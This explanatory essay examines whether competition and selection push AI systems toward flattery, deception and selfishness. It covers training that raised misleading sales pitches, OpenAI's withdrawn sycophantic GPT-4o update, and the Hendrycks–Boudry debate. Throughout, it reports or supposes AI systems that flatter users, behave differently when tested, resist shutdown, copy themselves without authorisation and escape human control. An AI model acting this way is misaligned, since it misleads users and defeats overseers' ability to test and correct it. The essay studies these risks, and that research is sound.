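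The detector's definitions were broad. Any number missing from the source counted as disinformation, for example when a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Phrases such as "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use, counted as populism. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation again increased, by an average of 18.0%, and so did populism, by an average of 19.3%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

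El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after training. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience. This shows that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people rewarded deception. The test covered 49 products, so if 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, only one or two in the test would have been. El and Zou did not test directly how often the audience chose a misleading pitch over an honest one for the same product.

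The experiment does show that training on an audience's choices can increase dishonesty even when the instructions forbid it. The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled but still appeared in fewer than one post in 20.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Real users have selected for a similar trait. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model agreed with users and flattered them excessively, and it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025).

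OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

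*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the company's leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. According to The Decoder's summary, the version OpenAI released won the user tests because people came back to it more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

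In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because they enjoy being praised, so return visits are only a proxy for usefulness.

Both the training and the user test had therefore favoured a version that OpenAI later rejected. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could do this because it controlled which version people used. If it had published the model's weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept using it.

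### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. By then GPT-4o no longer had the April update, though its critics still considered it too agreeable.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts over eight months. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Flattery may have contributed to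 some of these reasons, but people may also have valued the model's warmth or its help with creative work.

The campaign influenced later models. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said that feedback from users who preferred the model's warmth had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Later models thus inherited a trait that some customers liked, much as happens in a lineage under selection.

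OpenAI also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, months after it stopped being the default. A small group of devoted customers had influenced the product but could not keep the old model in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that they protested again before OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

### Do people prefer an assistant that flatters them?

Controlled experiments can separate flattery from the other things people liked about GPT-4o. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic AI rated its answers 9% higher in quality than the others rated theirs, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise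 or make amends. But the other AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared flattery with criticism, not with a balanced answer.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it more often cited feeling understood and ease of conversation, while those who chose the challenging AI more often cited objective advice.

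In a separate three-week study, people assigned to the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than those assigned to the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that looked only at ratings of its chatbot would not see this lower satisfaction.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model: the default, an "objective" version, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. When simulated users repeatedly pressed them to accept wrong answers, the objective version got 81.9% of questions right, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people who discussed political topics with the objective version rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5 on average, against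 4.41 for the default. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default, which already agreed with users most of the time.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people responses that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with the amount of validation up to a point, then fell.

These studies suggest that competition for approval would favour an agreeable assistant, but not unlimited flattery. They mostly measured ratings and intentions after short conversations, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of agreement from that of a warm tone. If people mainly want warmth, a developer could satisfy them without giving up accuracy.

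*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs or make personal decisions for them. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these harms. A developer who trained on those ratings without correcting for this could reinforce the behaviour.

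### A small model of hidden quality

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained a general version of this problem in 1991. If an employer rewards only the tasks that are easy to measure, the employee will neglect the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may stop teaching anything the test leaves out. Stronger rewards can make this worse, so a fixed wage is sometimes better.

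Suppose an AI developer has 100 hours to divide between visible quality, such as a pleasant style, and hidden quality, such as accuracy on questions the user can't check. If it spends v hours on the first and h on the second, the product's real value to the user is

6√v + 8√h.

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before. The best split is proportional to the squares of the two weights, 36 hours to 64, which gives a value of 36 + 64 = 100.

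But buyers choose by what they can see. If they can't see hidden quality at all, the developer sells the most by spending all 100 hours on visible quality, and the real value falls to 60. A rival that kept to the best division of hours would appear to offer only 36 and would lose its customers.

Now suppose the developer can also spend time making the product seem better than it is, for example by training it to sound certain when it is guessing. If d hours of this add 8√d to the buyer's impression and nothing to the real value, the most successful developer spends 36 hours on visible quality and 64 on false impressions. Its product seems worth 100 but is worth 36.

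| What buyers can see | Hours on visible quality | Hours on hidden quality | Hours on false impressions | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 36 | 64 | 0 | 100 |
| Half the value of hidden quality | 69 | 31 | 0 | 94 |
| Only visible quality | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Only visible quality, and sellers can mislead them | 36 | 0 | 64 | 36 |

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that if buyers in a competitive market have a weakness sellers can profit from, some seller will exploit it. A developer that tries many versions of a product and keeps the ones people choose may end up exploiting such a weakness without planning to or noticing, as OpenAI's update shows.

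The model assumes that visible and hidden quality compete for the same hours, which isn't always true. Better reasoning can make an answer both more impressive and more accurate, so competition over visible quality may improve hidden quality too. In Naveed and Fain's study, all four versions did about equally well on general knowledge when nobody pressed them to change their answers. The conflict appeared when the correct answer was not the one the user wanted.

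In the model, buyers who can see even half the value of hidden quality get a product worth 94. Imperfect tests could therefore help buyers a lot, if sellers can't easily game them.

### Which traits can buyers check?

Buyers can judge an assistant's price, speed and tone before they pay. After using it, they can tell whether its code runs and whether its summaries leave things out. They may never learn whether its medical advice was sound, how it would behave in a rare emergency, or whether its agreement with them was only flattery.

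People say they want honesty from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expected from it. But wanting honesty doesn't help much if buyers can't recognise it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so some of them might have paid extra for honest advice and received flattery.

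In Yu and Rau's study, trust fell at the highest levels of flattery, perhaps because it was easier to detect. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped trusting ChatGPT's feedback once they realised that it would validate almost anything, and others who found the validation helpful. A developer that wants to keep the first group has a commercial reason to limit at least the flattery those users notice.

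Business customers can check much more. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions can test several on thousands of old questions with known answers, and it loses money if the model makes mistakes. For customers who need predictable behaviour, OpenAI sells developers access to dated versions of some models that don't change when ChatGPT does, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how organisations can keep an older model for a limited time while they adapt their work to a new one. This is evidence of demand for reliability, though a reliable model isn't necessarily safe in other ways.

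Even a large company can miss rare failures when it tests an AI product. A buyer needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, and about three million for one that occurs once in a million. The buyer also needs to recognise the failure and to test under the conditions that cause it. Sellers are therefore much more likely to lose business over ordinary mistakes than over the risk of rare disasters.

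Companies can be held liable for harms that buyers don't detect in advance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. US federal law forbids deceptive business practices. El and Zou note that it could apply to a pitch in which their trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

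Such a law deters deception only if the expected penalty exceeds the profit. If a false statement earns a seller £1 and one in 50 leads to a penalty, the penalty has to be more than £50. When many customers each lose a small amount, often none of them brings a claim, and a flattered user may not know there is anything to complain about.

Damage to a company's reputation can change its behaviour faster than the courts can. The April update drew a public backlash. OpenAI withdrew it, then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests looked good. Suppliers may also restrict risky uses in advance. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's own models to write campaign statements, the company's system blocked the job because it concerned elections. It allowed the sales and social media tasks, where the same kind of training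 could also reward deception.

None of these pressures does much to protect people who aren't customers. If a chatbot persuades someone that he has nothing to apologise for, the friend he hurt suffers too. She can't give the answer a thumbs-down or switch to another assistant, and she will probably never know that a chatbot was involved.

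## Would competition among AI systems favour selfish ones?

Flattery and false confidence are familiar commercial vices, and people already have some ways to limit them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts something worse. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among companies and armies will probably favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, and that people could lose control of their future as a result. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

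1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

### Is natural selection in charge?

AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks notes that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier models, because its developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. But dog breeding also meets the conditions, and people stay in charge of it.

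Hendrycks thinks competition will gradually weaken human control of AI systems. For example, a company whose AI has run its advertising for a year without problems will stop checking the work, because checking costs money and its rivals may already have stopped. Eventually AIs will help build their successors, and a generation might last minutes instead of decades. He expects the strength of selection to depend on how many different AIs there are, how fast they change and how fiercely their makers compete.

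His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules in the chess program Deep Blue, but nobody fully understands the large neural networks that came later. This suggests that competition can reward something other than safety, but not that the winning systems were selfish.

### Why might cooperation leave people out?

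Hendrycks argues that selection produces selfishness, starting with an example from animals. A male lion often kills his rivals' cubs, which makes their mother ready to mate sooner. Lions that cared for every cub would leave fewer descendants. Similarly, a company is more likely to keep an AI that it can't easily remove from its daily operations than one it can easily switch off. And an AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so Hendrycks expects it to do better.

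Extra options aren't always an advantage. A shopkeeper choosing between two equally good cashiers would prefer the one who would never steal, if she could tell them apart. But she might feel differently about an AI that cheats the tax office on her behalf. The argument therefore works best for traits that buyers can't see, or that hurt someone other than the buyer.

Animals do cooperate, and Hendrycks considers whether the usual causes would protect people. One is kinship. Under a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, selection favours helping a relative when

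r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings r is 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra. Between a person and an AI, r is effectively zero, and no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows. AIs, however, could be near-copies of one another, which would favour helping each other.

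Another cause is reciprocity, in which animals help those that can return the favour. Hendrycks expects this to work with AIs only while people have something to offer them. He also doubts that very intelligent AIs would protect us out of morality. They would do so only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them.

Kinship and moral insight can explain how altruism arises when nobody is selecting for it. But a farmer can make his sheepdogs more obedient by breeding from the most obedient ones, even though they aren't related to him. Likewise, if developers keep the helpful AIs and discard the rest, helpfulness can spread without kinship or moral insight.

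### What does "selfish" mean without genes?

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI's information could be its code, weights or design. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but its behaviour is selfish in Hendrycks's sense because it helps spread the information the bee shares with the rest of the hive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

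By this standard, an AI behaves selfishly if it does a job well and leaves somebody unemployed, or if it helps researchers build a more capable model that is harder to understand. This broad meaning makes the conclusion more likely to be true but less alarming, since many successful machines have replaced workers. Hendrycks also warns of AIs that manipulate their overseers, seek power and resist being switched off. Such AIs would be selfish in the everyday sense, and this warning needs separate evidence. He acknowledges that selfishness in his sense doesn't always involve seeking power or self-preservation, because an agent may spread more of its information by giving up resources to its offspring, or even by dying for its relatives.

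Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, think the broad meaning is misleading. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by making the puppies irresistible isn't false, but it adds nothing to the observation that people like cute dogs. Boudry and Friederich would call a self-aware AI selfish if its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, were among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

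The campaign to save GPT-4o fits Hendrycks's definition, and he predicted in 2023 that people would become attached to charming AIs and protest plans to remove them. But the campaign is not evidence that GPT-4o wanted to survive.

### The comparison with domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks then relies on a fact about blind selection, which nobody directs. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now docile and obedient. Competition among dogs to be chosen was ruthless, yet it favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to do much the same as breeders, weeding out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance.

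They also argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian in other respects. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a system instead of waiting for small random improvements. These differences have more effect on how AI changes than on which traits succeed, so the argument depends mainly on who selects the systems and what they want.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that people can rarely choose the AIs they would ideally like, and instead choose whatever keeps them competitive. A developer that puts docility ahead of performance may lose to one that doesn't. On this view, the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little in practice.

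Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because regulators set standards and a disaster can ruin an airline. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Early critics of nuclear power feared that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced.

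The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Everyone can see a plane crash, and nuclear engineers know which failures to guard against, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI could cause harm in many more ways, which makes it harder to regulate. Aviation also became safer partly because people learned from accidents, and that method would not help if the first serious AI accident were irreversible.

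Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies might breed AIs to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, selection over many generations could produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species emerged from a wide variety of interactions with people, and they reject the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. If they are right, an AI's docility would be poor evidence that people control its copying.

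Domestication is also not always permanent. *Getting Back to Nature* reviews how domesticated animals and plants have established themselves outside human care, even though domestication can make it harder to thrive there. A reader of one of Boudry's essays points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. An escaped AI might likewise stay docile at first, but docility would probably fade if it hindered copying.

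### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why someone so pessimistic hadn't built a formal model, a common tool in both evolutionary biology and economics.

Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that most people don't want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to assume that people can offer AIs contracts, as they do with employees. In standard economic theory, an employer can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk, for example by having the worker pay a fixed fee and keep everything the work earns. The worker then loses money by slacking off. A worker who dislikes risk will slack off somewhat, but if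 AIs slacked off too much, people would stop investing in them.

Both assumptions have limits. Pleasing people can mean flattering them, as it did with the GPT-4o update. A contract works only if the AI values the payment and can't take it without doing the work. Cowen's general complaint is harder to answer, because Hendrycks describes pressures both for and against selfish AIs, and we can't tell from a verbal argument which are stronger.

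Suppose a hidden selfish trait makes a model sell 5% better, and developers catch and withdraw some of the models that have it. If they catch one in ten, the trait's fitness relative to honest models is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and it becomes rarer. If they catch only one in 50, its relative fitness is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and it spreads. Boudry's prediction would be right in the first case and Hendrycks's in the second. Researchers have since built formal models of when selection favours AIs that help people.

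### The 2026 exchange

The argument resumed in April 2026, when the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and were most worried about the ecosystem setting, in which nobody controls the copying. In a statement titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, said that a system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive. The institute added that the system wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the mammals it infects.

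Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers have bred cows for traits such as richer milk, which don't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, and greater intelligence is what lets people control animals.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs suggest that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but they can only choose moves, so they are much weaker evidence about agents that can write code and spend money.

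Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder controls a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform might select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack other systems. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs too, and that this variety makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish. If criminals breed harmful AIs, he argues, the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution.

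That distinction matters for prediction, because a criminal presumably wants an AI that obeys him. It is less reassuring about what might happen later, because an AI bred to evade filters and survive attempts to remove it would already have some of the traits it needed to persist without its owner.

In his PNAS letter "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but called the estimate of how close it is "overstated". For example, Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself, as a step towards the ecosystem setting, but Boudry points out in his essay that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which of its agents reproduce.

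### What outward behaviour can hide

Müller and colleagues replied in July that breeding could go wrong even if people stayed in control, because tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Developers who control every copy of a model can still fail to select against rare flaws. Suppose half the versions of a model have a flaw that causes a disaster once in a million uses, and developers discard any version that fails during 10,000 trials. About 99% of the flawed versions will pass, so their share falls only from 50% to 49.7%. A flawed version that people use a billion times will cause about a thousand disasters.

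The problem is worse if AI systems behave differently when observed. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

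Boudry and Friederich suspect this argument is circular. An AI that hides selfish aims from developers must already have those aims, so the argument doesn't explain where they came from. They add that a truly Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Their objection holds for an AI that starts out scheming, but selection can also produce misleading behaviour in systems that have no aims, as it did in Ofria's digital organisms. That required a strong advantage outside his test and many generations of unsupervised copying. Commercial AI systems may gain such an advantage if customers reward behaviour that safety tests forbid, but so far people have supervised most of the copying.

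Boudry also doubts that today's language models are really deceptive. He thinks they mostly continue whatever story they are given, so a prompt about a rogue AI produces text in which an AI goes rogue. He notes that developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining their models, and cites a post by Will Rinehart arguing that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. This is some evidence that domestication works, but those scores are also based on outward behaviour, so they can't rule out the failures that worry Müller and colleagues.

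### What if some AIs escape?

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control favours the AI systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one escaped AI in 10,000 has a trait that helps it hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait, and the survivors then multiply. The share of AIs with the trait rises to about 0.5% after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. A clean-up that missed nothing would leave no survivors to evolve, which is why Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute control over AI reproduction.

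Boudry agrees about the mechanism. He even finds it plausible that AIs are bound to escape, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt the escaped ones. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

Boudry acknowledges one exception, that humans drove several large species to extinction. This exception is uncomfortable because humans were much more intelligent than those species. He answers that escaped AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs as well as with people. People would then depend on the domesticated AIs being capable enough to win and reliably on humans' side.

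### Who controls the copying, and for how long?

Part of this dispute is about words. If competition forced a company's choice of AI, Hendrycks would call that choice natural selection, while Boudry and Friederich would call it domestication. Another part is about emphasis. Müller and colleagues compared the danger to a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the coronavirus, unlike AI, had a long history of evolution in animals. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people knew before the pandemic how such viruses could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have limited the risk.

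They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think society could collapse. Boudry thinks these outcomes are much less likely, but he supports their proposed safety measures against self-replicating AI and would probably ban such agents outright.

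The factual disagreement is about how much control people still have over the copying of AI systems and how quickly that could change. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They regard this as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution, not a result of it. Boudry thinks that current methods haven't brought AI to the verge of a Darwinian regime. Whether greater intelligence makes AIs harder to control is also a question of fact, and it can't be settled by the examples of chess programs and cows.

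In another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh propose measuring how close a system is to evolving by itself. Assessors would check whether it can create new copies, whether changes persist from one copy to the next, how new variants arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach outside its own software. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record the ancestry of their prompts, memories, tools and models. A system that could rent its own cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision would fail the assessment.

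Rana and Singh sum up the test as "Can this system become a lineage?" They set mostly yes-or-no limits and don't specify how much variation or persistence is too much. Even so, the ancestry records could help settle the argument. If they showed a growing number of copies made without a person's approval, Boudry would have reason to worry sooner. Even if the records stayed complete and every copy had an approved parent, Müller and colleagues would still have to worry about what the tests had missed.

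## When could selection favour AI that helps people?

Since at least the early 1990s, economists have asked why people care about fairness or about others if those who gain the most leave the most successors. Their answers show when concern for others can survive competition. A November 2026 model of competing AI lineages uses related ideas to predict when selection would favour AI that helps people.

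### When others can see what you want

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modelled people who act on their own preferences, while material gains determine which preferences spread. As Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in the survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Güth and Yaari studied a simple two-player game in which each player knew the other's preferences. A taste for reciprocity proved stable, meaning that a few newcomers with different preferences could not displace it.

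Reciprocity includes revenge. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) showed that people who retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the damage can be more successful than people who don't. One reason is that anyone who knows they retaliate will hesitate to harm them.

Visible preferences can also help people cooperate. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a selfish population, everybody cheats and gets 1. Then a few newcomers arrive who like mutual cooperation so much that they will cooperate with anyone they expect to do the same. They cooperate with each other and cheat everybody else. If they make up 1% of the population and meet at random, they average 1.01 points while the selfish players still get 1, so the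 newcomers spread.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalised this in 2007. When players can see each other's preferences, a way of playing can be stable only if the players couldn't all do better by switching to another. When preferences are hidden and players meet at random, stable populations behave as if everyone were selfish.

Being predictable can benefit bullies too. In another of the survey's games, two players who fight lose 1 point each, and two who give way get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. Against each other, selfish players fight two-thirds of the time and average 0.67 points. But a bully, who is known always to fight, gets 4 against a selfish player, whose best response is to give way. Banerjee and Weibull found that bullies and selfish players can coexist in such games. With these payoffs, 10 of every 13 players would be bullies.

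### When like meets like

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked what happens when people can't see each other's preferences, but those with similar preferences meet more often than chance would predict. For example, relatives do, and neighbours may too.

Suppose almost everyone plays strategy x, and a few newcomers play y. Write π(y, x) for the payoff from playing y against x. If newcomers meet each other with probability σ, however rare they are, their average payoff is

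(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

Newcomers can't get ahead if setting y equal to x maximises this formula. Selection therefore favours people who act as if they were maximising it. They give some weight to their own payoff and some to the payoff they would get if everyone did as they do. Alger and Weibull call the second weight the degree of morality, and it equals σ, the degree to which like meets like. For siblings, σ is 1/2.

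In one example, two cooperators get 5 points each and two cheats get 3 each. If only one player cheats, the cheat gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. When people meet at random (σ = 0), they always cheat. When σ is 1/2, they cooperate two-thirds of the time, and at 2/3 or above they always cooperate.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* disputes the result with a counterexample and proposes a way to repair it. It also argues that if players can choose their actions at random, any stable preference will produce the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which values the other player's payoff directly. The disagreement is about which kind of concern for others survives selection.

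Hendrycks's point about kinship applies to either kind in AI, since each would favour cooperation between copies of the same system but not help for people. The remaining possibility is repayment, which Alger and Weibull deliberately excluded from their model by ruling out partner choice and mimicry. But people do choose which AI to use, and an AI might imitate a more helpful one.

### Help that people repay

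In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour helping people if helping slows an AI's own spread. Their unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances that share an inherited policy form a lineage. In each cycle of training and use, which lasts roughly three months to a year, an instance either uses all its resources to create more instances or devotes a fraction c of them to a service to people, such as public health work. Selection acts on the trait f, the share of a lineage's instances that help.

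Healthier and richer people can support more AI, but this benefits every lineage, including those that used none of their resources to help. If people treat all AIs alike, selection therefore favours AI that gives no help at all, even if AI depends completely on people.

Helping can spread only if people favour the instances that help. In the model, people can reward those instances in ordinary times or restore them after a disaster. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. Such a disaster occurs with probability p in each cycle. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they identify the helpful ones. A lineage may also recover partly by itself, and a is its capacity to do so, as a fraction of what people provide to an instance they restore.

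Without ordinary rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1).

The share is zero if the result is negative and 1 if the result is above 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance against a shared failure. It rises when failures are more common and falls when helping is a greater burden. Leakage is the protection that unhelpful instances get because people make mistakes. Substitution is the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

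Suppose failures strike in 2% of cycles, helping costs 10% of an instance's resources, and people are 95% accurate. If the lineage can't recover by itself, then

f = 0.02/0.1 − 0.98 × 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.200 − 0.054 ≈ 0.146.

Three lineages with different values of f would compare as follows:

| Share that helps | New instances in an ordinary cycle, relative to no help | Instances people restore after a failure | Average log growth per cycle, relative to no help |
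|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.146 | 98.5% | 18% | +0.011 |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | −0.044 |

The mixed lineage gives up a little growth in ordinary cycles and saves more than three times as many instances after a failure. Failures are so rare that helping all the time would sacrifice too much growth for the protection it gives. The mixed lineage's advantage is small, and it would take about 61 cycles to double in size relative to the lineage that never helps.

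The result is sensitive to people's mistakes. The selected share falls to about 0.08 at 90% accuracy and to zero below about 86%. The result is also sensitive to autonomy. At 95% accuracy, a lineage whose own capacity to recover is a tenth of what people provide would help only about 4% of the time. If that capacity were more than about 13% of what people provide, the lineage would not help at all. Perfect accuracy raises this limit only to about 20%.

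Rewards in ordinary times have a much stronger effect. Suppose people give the instances they favour a bonus of B times an instance's ordinary output, with the same accuracy as before. Selection then favours helping all the time if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of relatedness. In the example, a bonus of about 11% would be enough, even if failures were very rare. A bonus of 5% would raise the selected share from 0.15 to about 0.31. The model therefore somewhat supports Cowen's view that people could keep AIs useful by paying them, as long as the payments reach the right ones.

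### Why the conditions may not last

AI lineages could spend resources on their own backups instead of on people. In the example, spending 1% of output on helping people earns extra restoration worth 9% of what people provide to an instance they restore. If spending the same 1% on backups produced more than that, selection would favour backups alone. Lo and Zhao's lineages stop helping people abruptly, as soon as backups become the better investment.

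Growth alone can have the same effect. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each AI instance gets less of it as the number of instances grows, while its own ability to recover stays the same. If AI can keep growing without people, its help to them eventually disappears for good. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the number of instances, and that help may return when there is enough repair work for each one.

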